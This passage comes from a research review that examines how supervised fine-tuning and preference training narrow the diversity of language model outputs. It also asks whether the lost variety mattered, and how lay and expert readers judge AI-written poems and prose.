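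DPO's effect also varied by task, which its average doesn't show. In the Instruct line, DPO had its largest effects on summaries, code reasoning, mathematics and factual questions. In story writing, the task where people would most want variety, it removed 9 points after SFT had removed 49. SFT did most of the narrowing on that task in both lines.

#### Why the two lines are hard to compare

The developers started the Instruct line's SFT from the Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had already lost most of its variety in its own SFT, and they trained it again on the broader set of examples. The 38-point loss is therefore the loss that remained after two rounds of SFT. The second round restored a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed. Imitation training can evidently widen the range of a model's outputs as well as narrow it, although some of the recovery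 may come from retraining a collapsed model on almost anything new.

DPO never came first in any model line, so its effect on a model that SFT had not already narrowed is unknown. If the stages had run in a different order, the share of the narrowing attributed to each might have been different.

RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning need not remove much variety, but its rewards, which covered areas such as mathematics, code and following instructions, had little to do with most of the tasks. Nothing rewarded better stories, and an AI judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the finished Think and Instruct models' stories. Some of the variety that Think and Instruct lost on other tasks consisted of wrong answers.

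The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. The lower temperature reduced the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average, far less than supervised fine-tuning did. They report this check only for the base model.

#### Different words, similar meanings

Across the 15 tasks, average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Wording did not become more uniform in the same way. In story writing, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may come from less repetition, since a base model that gets stuck repeating itself also scores low.

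Contradiction between answers fell less. On contested topics, the measure went from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in the final Think model and 0.95 in the final Instruct model. The Think model's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, even though their embeddings had moved much closer together. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or contradicting itself by accident.

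#### Whose preferences?

Very little of this is evidence about human taste, because DPO removed 23 points of variety without requiring human raters to find any response familiar or appealing. Most of the preference pairs came from Delta Learning, a method that pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker model's and treats the stronger model's as preferred. The Instruct line also used pairs that a GPT model had judged.

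These pairs may even have made DPO resemble SFT. If the preferred responses mostly come from one strong model, DPO trains towards that model's habits. Training might have removed more or less variety if human raters had chosen among responses from many sources.

### Two other tests of preference training

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked whether a model can represent the differences between people's concepts. In one experiment, models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". The researchers simulated 150 people with each model, for example by opening the prompt with someone's age, home town and occupation, and got two answers from each simulated person.

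The score measures the gap between how much two people's answers differ and how much one person's two answers differ. These amounts will be about the same if everyone shares the same loose associations, but if people have distinct associations, each person will be more consistent than the group. Real people scored 15.8, and every model scored lower.

In the other experiment, models answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of a word. That probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians among people. Most models were well below these figures, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals.

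Models with preference training were usually less diverse than their counterparts without it, though the Gemma models were an exception in some conditions. On average, preference training lowered the colour score by about 0.5 and the probability of multiple concepts by about 0.08. The drop in colour score is small compared with the human score of 15.8. The models without preference training, most of which had gone through SFT, were already far less diverse than people.

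The study compared five pairs of models. Four pairs tested AI feedback, and the fifth compared the base version of Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained on human ratings. The base model gave so many invalid answers that the researchers dropped its results from both experiments, which left no usable comparison for human feedback. In some of the other pairs, the two models were trained separately from the same base model, so they could differ for reasons other than preference training.

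*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) concludes, by contrast, that RLHF does not make the collapse worse. Four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models answered 15 prompts asking for expository prose on topics such as remote work or climate change. The study compares how often 24 markers of style, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and "delve into", appear in these answers and in large collections of human text.

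The frequency of style markers does not measure output diversity. A model that wrote 16 different coffee jokes under 16 headers would appear badly collapsed on this measure, while one that repeated the mugging joke 16 times in plain prose might appear normal. The study's findings about style could be entirely correct without showing whether preference training reduces the number of ideas.

Its evidence on style is weak too. From base to instruction-tuned model, average overuse of the markers rose by 1,194%, 174% and 138% in three pairs and fell by 14% in the fourth. None of these changes was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.26 to 0.89), and Mahapatra treats this as evidence that alignment training makes no difference. A test that can't detect a rise of 1,194% is too imprecise to support that conclusion. More than four-fifths of the first model's total also comes from a single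 marker, headers, which it used about 2,000 times as often as the human text did.

According to the study, only the two pairs of Llama models included RLHF. Each pair compares a base model with a finished assistant, so the differences reflect the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. Overuse rose in one pair and fell slightly in the other.

### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that users tired of one assistant's answers would gain less than they might expect by switching to another company's. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and chose 100 for testing. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, and the paper gives detailed results for 25 of the models.

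For a single model, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, a DeepSeek model and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

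Schaeffer and colleagues question how much of this similarity is unusual. In their data, 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas had a cosine similarity above 0.8 because they answered the same prompt. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with responses to unrelated prompts, which they describe in the current version of their paper as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

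The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and had a language model label the metaphors in 750 answers. Rivers appeared in 80.5%, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%. The figures total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.

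They also labelled answers from 43 of the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of these answers and weaving in 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were at least as concentrated as it suggested. However, answers about time were more concentrated than those on most of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Neither group asked people for metaphors about time. "Time is a river" is a common image in human writing, and many people given one attempt would probably choose it. Without a human comparison, we can't tell how much of the concentration is specific to AI. Both groups also studied finished models, so their results don't show which training stage is responsible. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear and suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs as possible explanations. Raters with similar tastes at different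 companies could also produce the pattern, but neither study tests this.

#### Has it become worse?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the same 100 open-ended requests as Jiang and colleagues, plus the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which the test-taker thinks of original uses for ordinary objects such as a shoe. They grouped the models into nine successive periods and measured the embedding distance between answers from different providers within each period.

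On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some providers had more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per provider in each period. The trend was downward every time on both sets of prompts.

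Each model answered each prompt once, so the study measures whether models resemble one another, not whether any one model repeats itself. For the Alternate Uses Task, the researchers converted each model's whole list of uses into a single vector, so lists that became more alike in length or layout could appear to contain more similar ideas. Patel and colleagues make no claim about the cause, but they note that distillation (training one model on another's outputs), shared data and common training methods could all contribute.

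*The One-Word Census* (2026) finds a less uniform trend. It scores models on how far their one-word answers depart from the consensus. Newer models gave more conventional answers in four of six major families: GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. DeepSeek's scores went up and down. Claude's fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, then rose to 1.67 for Opus 5, 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. More capable models apparently don't have to give more conventional answers, though outsiders don't know what Anthropic changed.

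### Human feedback, example answers and chat formats

The evidence is strongest for SFT data as a cause of the narrowing. In Olmo 3, imitating two teachers removed 62% of the base model's variety before any preference training, and imitating a broader set of sources restored some of it. The earlier finding that models' stories became more predictable mainly during SFT also supports this. But the evidence comes from only a few open models with about 7 billion parameters, and SFT on more varied examples could remove much less variety.

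Human feedback could still be partly responsible for a loss of range that appears during SFT, because the example answers came from models that had preference training of their own. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers, had been through a stage with preference-based reward models, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human ratings. If those stages narrowed the teachers' answers, a student could learn the narrower range by imitating them, and the loss would be attributed to SFT in a stage-by-stage comparison.

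Kirk and colleagues' comparison is the most direct evidence that training on human feedback further reduces variety after SFT. The size of that loss in current assistants is unknown. Olmo 3's preference pairs came largely from AI models, and Murthy and colleagues lost their only comparison involving human ratings. In the small chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues described earlier, training against a learned reward model hardly changed the number of distinct kinds of answer. These findings suggest that preference training can narrow outputs, sometimes substantially, but they don't establish how much of the narrowing is due to human taste.

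The format of a conversation can reduce variety without any change to the model. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) for the finding that chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, cause diversity to collapse. Janus had noticed a similar effect in 2022 with text-davinci-002, which chose random numbers fairly evenly when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, but much less evenly when the same code appeared inside a chat. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) links another kind of format, structured output, to less varied answers.

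Karouzos and colleagues argue that the collapse in Olmo 3 lies in the model's weights, not in its format. To test this, they made the Think models answer without reasoning, and they report that variety did not recover. That holds for most of their tasks, but not for the three summarisation tasks, where the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, 0.09 to 0.22 and 0.09 to 0.17. An AI judge rated the summaries much lower without reasoning, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries.

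The test also concerned reasoning, not the chat template, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that templates matter. Developers normally use a chat template with an assistant and plain text with a base model, so comparing the two can mix the effect of training with the effect of the format. No study described here measures how large each effect is.

To separate the causes, researchers would need one SFT model and one set of response pairs, labelled once by people and once by an AI judge. They could train a copy of the model on each set of labels, then sample all three models with and without a chat template. Comparing each trained copy with the SFT model would show the effect of preference training, comparing the two copies would show the effect of using human rather than AI raters, and comparing outputs with and without the template would show the effect of the format.

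## How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

A base model asked for a coffee joke may produce a latte recipe, half a forum post, or a joke with no punchline. These failures count as diversity, so much of the variety that post-training removes may not have been worth keeping.

### Counting only usable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested this objection by counting only outputs that were both usable and different from one another. If a model gives $K$ responses to a prompt, its quality-adjusted diversity is

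$$D=\frac{\text{number of different usable responses}}{K}$$

Suppose you ask a base model and a trained model for a coffee joke 20 times each. Only five of the base model's responses work as jokes, but all five are different. All 20 of the trained model's responses work, but 13 are the mugging joke and the other seven are all different.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable jokes | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
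| Different usable jokes | 5 | 8 |
| Quality-adjusted diversity | 25% | 40% |
| Pairs of usable jokes that differ | 100% | 59% |

The trained model produces more usable jokes, but any two of them are more likely to be the same. Which matters more depends partly on how often people ask. If the trained model can produce only these eight jokes and the base model keeps producing new ones at the same rate, the base model leads by ten jokes to eight after 40 requests. Shypula and colleagues took 32 responses per prompt and say further work should check whether some kinds of model run out of new outputs sooner than others.

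The main test used 108 programming tasks that described a function's input but left the model to decide what the function should do. A program counted as usable if it returned a value for every test input without an error. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test. These checks don't need an AI judge, but the standard for usability is low, since a function that ignores its input and always returns zero would pass.

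Models with every kind of post-training scored higher than the base models on this measure, and those with SFT alone scored 1.36 standard deviations higher. Preference-trained models scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than SFT models, but 1.86 lower on embedding distance, which ignores quality. Among usable programs, those from preference-trained models also differed less in what they computed, by 1.31 standard deviations. As in the joke example, the extra usable programs outweighed the repetition among them.

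However, the "preference-trained" models here fall into two groups. DPO models had an advantage of only 0.39 over SFT models, which could easily be due to chance. Models that had gone through reinforcement learning had a much larger advantage, 2.49. All of these were versions of Tülu 3, whose reinforcement learning used checkable rewards, so most of the gain may have little to do with preferences.

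#### Quality-adjusted stories

No program can decide whether a story is usable, so for 100 creative writing prompts, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories. They scored each pair by multiplying the two quality ratings together and then by one minus the similarity. The table gives average scores out of 100 for one family of models, prompted without example stories.

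| Model | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Quality-adjusted diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 32 | 70 | 10 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 59 | 60 | 20 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 89 | 31 | 18 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 91 | 25 | 19 |

SFT doubled the adjusted score. DPO then halved the variety but raised quality, so the adjusted score hardly changed. The same pattern holds across four pairs of Tülu models and three prompt formats, where the SFT and DPO models both average 16.9. In its statistical comparison, the paper reports a large advantage for preference-trained models on stories, which is hard to reconcile with these raw scores. The raw scores suggest only that better quality made up for the lost variety.

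Even that depends on the formula, which multiplies by the quality of both stories. Raising average quality from 59 to 91 therefore multiplies the score by about 2.4, enough to offset the loss of more than half the variety. If quality counted only once, the final model would score about a third lower than the SFT model. The formula reflects a value judgement about how much quality should compensate for sameness, and no argument is given for it.

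There is less evidence about models trained on human ratings, such as Llama 2 Chat. It scored slightly above its base model in both sizes when the prompt had no examples, but below it when the prompt had two.

### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues used a different method to separate useful from useless variety in Olmo 3. On tasks with checkable answers, they measured the embedding distance among all 16 responses to a prompt and among only the correct ones. If post-training had only removed errors, the distance among correct responses would stay the same. The share of the drop that persists among correct responses measures narrowing beyond the removal of errors.

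The share of the drop in variety that persisted among correct answers varied greatly between tasks. It was 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. It was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and less than 10% for HumanEval, another programming test.

The paper's scores for the finished models imply that correct answers account for a higher share of the narrowing on some tasks. On MBPP, the distance among all programs fell by 0.202, from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model. Among correct programs it fell by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064, which is 65% of the total drop. The same calculation gives 62% for the final Instruct model, and 91% to 95% for the two models on IFEval. The paper does not explain how it calculated the 38%, so the exact split is uncertain, but in both sets of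 figures a much larger share of the narrowing is among correct answers on IFEval than on MBPP.

The base model's results help explain the difference. On IFEval, its correct answers were nearly as varied as all its answers (0.333 against 0.349), so removing the wrong ones could not have reduced variety much. On MBPP, only about a fifth of its programs were correct, and the incorrect ones added a lot of variety.

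The method may also understate the narrowing, because it measures variety only on problems that a model solved at least twice. For a weak model, these are probably the easier problems, where correct solutions may resemble one another anyway. The base model's correct answers would then look less varied than they might across all the problems.

#### What varied correct answers are good for

Different routes to the same answer can help even someone who only wants the answer. When a model tries a problem several times and takes the most common result, variety helps because mistakes made in different ways tend not to agree. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model's first answer was correct 56% of the time, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 80%. The final Think model gained only 0.4 percentage points, partly because it was already correct 93% of the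 time.

A comparison of equally accurate models avoids this ceiling. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both answered about 49% correctly. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Variety therefore had practical value here. On GSM8K, however, variety did not make up for the base model's lower accuracy, and the narrower Think model was still more accurate after voting.

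### Better stories of fewer kinds

The Vendi Score measures the effective number of different stories in a set. Across 16 stories, Olmo 3's base model scored 6.9, while the final Think and final Instruct models both scored 2.6. Yet the AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time.

SFT caused most of the loss of variety, but also most of the improvement. After SFT, the Think model's stories already won 96.8% of comparisons and the Instruct model's won 93.1%. Preference training with DPO then brought a small improvement and a small loss of variety in the Instruct model, raising its win rate to 96.9% and lowering its Vendi Score from 3.2 to 2.8.

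The win rate does not show whether the loss of variety was worthwhile. The judge compared one story with another, so a model that wrote the same good story 16 times would have done just as well. Karouzos and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts as supplementary evidence because AI judges have known limits, which are particularly serious for fiction.

The trained models could also have a high average win rate and still have lost the stories most worth keeping. The base model won nearly 3% of the comparisons, and its best stories could have been of kinds that the trained models no longer write. On a programming test, running the code shows which of the lost outputs worked, but for stories, someone would have to read the base model's outputs, set aside the failures, and check whether the trained models could still produce anything like the good ones.

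### Several answers in one response

A model can also become less varied across responses because each response contains more. Asked five times for one coffee joke, a base model might tell five different jokes, while an assistant might list all five in every response. The assistant's responses would be identical, but the user would still get all five jokes.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this explains much of the apparent loss. *Distributional pluralism* means that different views appear across many responses. *Overton pluralism* means that one response presents the range of reasonable views. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society regards as acceptable.

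The researchers compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on human ratings, though supervised fine-tuning also contributed to its behavior. They asked each model 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended ones, such as who is the greatest woman in history. Each model answered every question five times. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while Llama 2 Chat usually presented both sides. Llama 2 Chat was also much more consistent in the stance it took.

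To find out what was lost, Lake and colleagues compared each of Llama 2 Chat's responses to the open-ended questions with five base model responses to the same question. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base response was and how much of its information the trained response covered. Base responses with a lot of information that the trained response left out tended to be unhelpful. The researchers found little sign that training had suppressed useful information.

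Longer responses make this result easier to achieve. Llama 2 Chat's responses averaged 412 words on the controversial questions and 552 on the open-ended ones, compared with 37 and 149 for the base model. A much longer response will cover more of what a short one says, and GPT-4 may have rated some responses as unhelpful because they were short and one-sided. If so, the result would not reflect the loss of blunt but well-judged answers.

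Uniform responses are not always this broad. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to the controversial questions averaged only 98 words, yet they shared more words with one another than Llama 2 Chat's did (an overlap of 0.45 against 0.36). The study has no base version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it cannot show how much of this similarity came from training.

Lake and colleagues also tried to make the base models behave like assistants without further training, by putting example questions and responses in the prompt along with a short summary of the trained model's response. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base responses overlapped with Llama 2 Chat's response by 0.33 on average, almost as much as Llama 2 Chat's own responses overlapped with one another (0.34). They conclude that training selects a useful part of what the base model can already do and adds little. But the summary already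 contained the main content of the answer, so the test shows that the base model could express these answers, not that it would have produced them without the summary.

The study covered only two sets of English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its argument also applies better to some requests than others. An assistant can fit several facts, suggestions or jokes into one response, but it can't merge five short stories into one without losing most of what made them different. A summary of both sides of a dispute is also a poor substitute when the reader wants a forceful argument for one side.

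### One user and a whole population

A person who needs one coffee joke for a speech benefits from a model that always tells its best one. It doesn't matter if a thousand other people get the same joke, unless they tell it to the same audience.

The interests of an individual and a group can conflict even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose ten research teams ask a model how to approach a problem. The best approach has a 30% chance of working, and if all ten teams try it, they succeed or fail together. If the model instead gives them ten independent approaches, each with a 10% chance, the probability that at least one works is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Each team gets worse advice, but the group is more than twice as likely to solve the problem.

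Raters see one pair of responses at a time, so they can't account for the value of variety across users. A model that serves every user well could therefore still make the group worse off.

Experiments on writing and brainstorming suggest that AI help makes people's work more alike. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas. According to Shypula and colleagues, Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with help from an RLHF-trained model were less varied than essays written with help from a base model. That comparison comes closer to testing the effect of training, because both groups had AI help. But it can't isolate the effect of human ratings, because supervised fine-tuning may also have contributed.

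A much larger study by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covered more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that the variability of writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT arrived, and that higher AI use went with further declines in the complexity of language. The timing suggests that ChatGPT played a part, though other changes in who was writing and what they wrote about could have contributed.

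The rewriting part of the study is better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of texts, according to Nature Asia. The rewritten texts kept their core content, but the variance in their complexity fell by 21% to 50%, according to the abstract on The Living Library. That is a fall of about 11% to 29% in standard deviation. Predictions of writers' personal traits from their writing also became less accurate after AI editing.

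These results show what happens when people use finished assistants, but they don't show that RLHF is responsible. SFT could produce the same effect, and so could millions of people consulting the same few models. In the rewriting test, style became more uniform but content stayed much the same, so the test is not evidence that people's ideas have converged.

Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* describes a March 2026 opinion paper in which a team led by Morteza Dehghani at the University of Southern California argues that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think. The team warns that this could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and its ability to adapt. The ten research teams illustrate how that could happen, but the paper doesn't measure such a loss.

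AI help can also change the position a writer takes. In a user study, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the assigned question. Assistants that habitually present both sides, as Llama 2 Chat did, may be part of the reason. A balanced response shows one reader more views, but if many writers copy that balance, fewer of them will argue for any view.

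## Do quick judgements miss depth and originality?

A rater who reads two responses once and picks one may not notice which has more depth. Researchers have tested for this by comparing the judgements of ordinary readers and experts, and by collecting a second judgement after someone has used the work. Most of these studies test how people judge text, and only a few test what happens to a model trained on such judgements.

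### Readers who preferred ChatGPT's poems

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known comparison of human and AI poems in 2024. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, notes that Porter and Machery kept the first five poems it wrote for each poet, whatever the quality.

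Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that 1,634 people tried to tell AI poems from human ones and were right about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including rhythm and originality. Those who didn't know who wrote the poems rated the AI ones higher on average.

Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they complained more often about human poems than AI poems not making sense. The poem they most often mistook for AI was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire of that newspaper's readers.

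Few of these people knew much about poetry, and 90.4% read it a few times a year or less. The study had no panel of critics or poets, so it can't show how experts would have rated the same poems. Davis, a computer scientist, thinks the 50 AI poems contain almost no original thought, metaphor or phrase. Leaving out one that copied Chaucer, he found that 42 of the other 49 use four-line stanzas, and nearly all keep to a plain alternating metre. He calculates that a simple rule about stanzas and rhyme would sort about 88% of the poems correctly. The participants evidently didn't know what to look for, and Davis expects that a few labelled examples would have raised their scores a great deal.

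The choice of poets also favoured the AI. Davis points out that most of the ten did not write for a mass audience, and that Kipling or Frost might have done better. The experiment therefore can't show whether readers liked AI poems or just easy ones. The gap between readers and critics is an old one. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 unsigned poems, and one student called a poem among them, by Gerard Manley Hopkins, the worst he had ever read.

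All the AI poems came from one finished model. The study included no poems from an earlier version of that model, so the result is evidence about readers' taste, but not about how preference training changed ChatGPT's poetry.

### Literary prose and two kinds of reader

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had trained and untrained readers judge the same texts. They hired 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

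For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author, and used them to generate the AI excerpts. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, better written | 58% | 70% |
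| Fine-tuned AI, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports odds ratios throughout but gives percentages like these only for the fine-tuned models. Its odds ratios are the squares of the ordinary odds (a 70% share gives odds of 2.33, and the paper reports 5.42), so the percentages here for prompted AI are calculated from their square roots. The trained writers' odds ratio of 0.13 on quality therefore means that they chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, not that they preferred it by nearly eight to one.

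Trained writers and general readers thus disagreed about which prompted excerpts were better written. The general readers also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about the quality of the prompted excerpts was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers.

Even a mild group preference like this could have a large effect in training. Suppose a model started out equally likely to write either kind of prose. In the exact solution described earlier, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, training on the general readers' 57–43 preference would lead it to write the AI kind about 94% of the time. Training on the trained writers' preference would lead it to write the human kind almost always, so the result would depend on which group the developer hired.

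After fine-tuning, the trained writers now slightly preferred the AI prose, and the general readers preferred it by a wider margin. The fine-tuned models had started as GPT-4o, with all its earlier post-training, so fine-tuning on a few books could undo enough of that training's effect on the prose to please expert readers. But the evidence is thinner than the number of readers suggests, because the second round used only 30 AI excerpts, one from each of 30 models fine-tuned on different authors.

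The result is also weak evidence about longer work, because a 450-word excerpt can't show whether a plot is coherent or a character develops. Both sides were also imitating someone else from a detailed description of the content, which left less room for originality than writing their own stories would have.

General readers outside this sample also seem to prefer AI prose, at least weakly. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI text.

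### What the readers were looking for

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons that the trained writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers praised prose that flowed well or was easier to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying what made it so. One general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for very long sentences, asked why the sentences were so unbearably long.

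The trained writers wrote more (126 words on average, against 79) and discussed the narrator's point of view, what the characters' behaviour revealed, and whether an image served the theme. A close reader would probably notice these things more often than a hurried one. The trained writers also tended to identify the same strengths and faults as one another.

The groups also differed in pay. The trained writers earned $75 for comparing ten pairs on quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Better pay may have made the trained writers more careful, which could explain some of their apparent expertise. Experts can also judge on immediate appeal. After learning that a favourite excerpt was AI-generated, one trained writer admitted to having looked mainly for readability and perhaps picked the easier text over the more original one.

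The trained writers may also have been reacting to signs that the text was written by AI. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, and the higher an excerpt scored on the detector, the less the trained writers liked it. The scores had little effect on general readers' preferences. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and the trained writers' dislike. The detector flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts, and for those, clichés no longer explained any of the link. The original verdicts may therefore partly reflect weariness with a familiar style, as with the overused phrases in research papers, rather than a judgement that the writing lacked depth.

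Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, analysed five earlier datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text and estimated how much each feature mattered to each reader. They then clustered the readers without using any information about who they were. Most of the lay readers fell into one group, and most of the critics and professional writers into the other. The lay group gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, while the expert group gave more to the range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes of mood.

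Lay readers in these data did not prefer plain writing. In the one dataset where they preferred AI texts overall, those texts had longer sentences and a richer vocabulary than the human ones, yet scored as easier to read. A text's predictability to a language model mattered about equally to both groups. The weights don't show whether readers liked or disliked predictability, so they aren't evidence for or against the typicality bias discussed earlier.

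The share of comparisons won by AI texts fell from 58% among business students to 23% among literature students, 13% among critics in one study and 2% among critics and writers in another. But the human writing was also better. The business students read synopses by average writers, while the two expert panels read work by the Spanish novelist Patricio Pron and stories from *The New Yorker*. Because every dataset used different stories, nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the readers.

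### Preferring text that seems artificial

People sometimes prefer an answer even when they suspect a machine wrote it. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) paired AI answers with real ones from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and had 100 people judge 134 pairs. The AI answer seemed less human in 93.3% of comparisons. But when asked which answer they would like or endorse, people still chose the AI answer 60.4% of the time (95% interval 52% to 68%).

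Both questions appeared on the same screen, so the first may have influenced the second. If it didn't, the result suggests that readers weren't simply mistaking AI writing for human writing. Clicking "like" measures immediate appeal much better than it measures depth. But the result doesn't show that readers were wrong to prefer the AI writing, because nobody checked which answers were more accurate or useful.

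Zhang and colleagues also compared what AI models add to make an answer popular with what ranks highly on the three websites. When asked for a more engaging answer, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. On the websites, highly ranked answers stood out more for emotion and memorable expression, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with lower rank. So online voters' tastes alone can't account for the models' heavily explained style. When the researchers cut and rewrote over-explained passages, the AI answers won 67.4% of comparisons, though the margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier result.

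Experts can also prefer AI prose in their own field. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked GPT-3.5 to improve paragraphs from natural language processing papers, then had 20 researchers in the field compare 200 originals with their revisions, with two judging each pair. The researchers found the revisions clearer (by 0.38 standard deviations) and more exciting (0.26). The revisions had a small advantage in authenticity (0.12), and the difference in trustworthiness could easily be due to chance.

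Five of the researchers were interviewed afterwards and were mostly negative about AI writing, in contrast with the ratings. They also found every quality except clarity hard to judge. Some of the instructions to GPT-3.5 asked for clearer or more readable text, so the gain in clarity is not surprising.

According to Miletić and Falk, models asked to improve a paragraph often remove its references, a drawback of the revisions that these questions could easily miss. The paragraph reads more smoothly without references, but researchers need them to check a claim or build on it. The study didn't ask anyone to use the text in that way, so it can't show whether the revisions were worse as papers even though they read better.

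### Can an AI judge stand in for the expert?

An AI judge would solve part of the problem if it could rate text like an expert for the price of a crowdworker. On news summaries, it seems to come fairly close. In the SummEval dataset, experts and crowdworkers rated the same summaries, and the two groups' ratings are almost unrelated. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that one AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

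The judge probably didn't cause the lower figure, since a panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowd's varied mainly with the article being summarised. Differences between articles would be useless for training, since anything due to the prompt cancels out in a preference pair.

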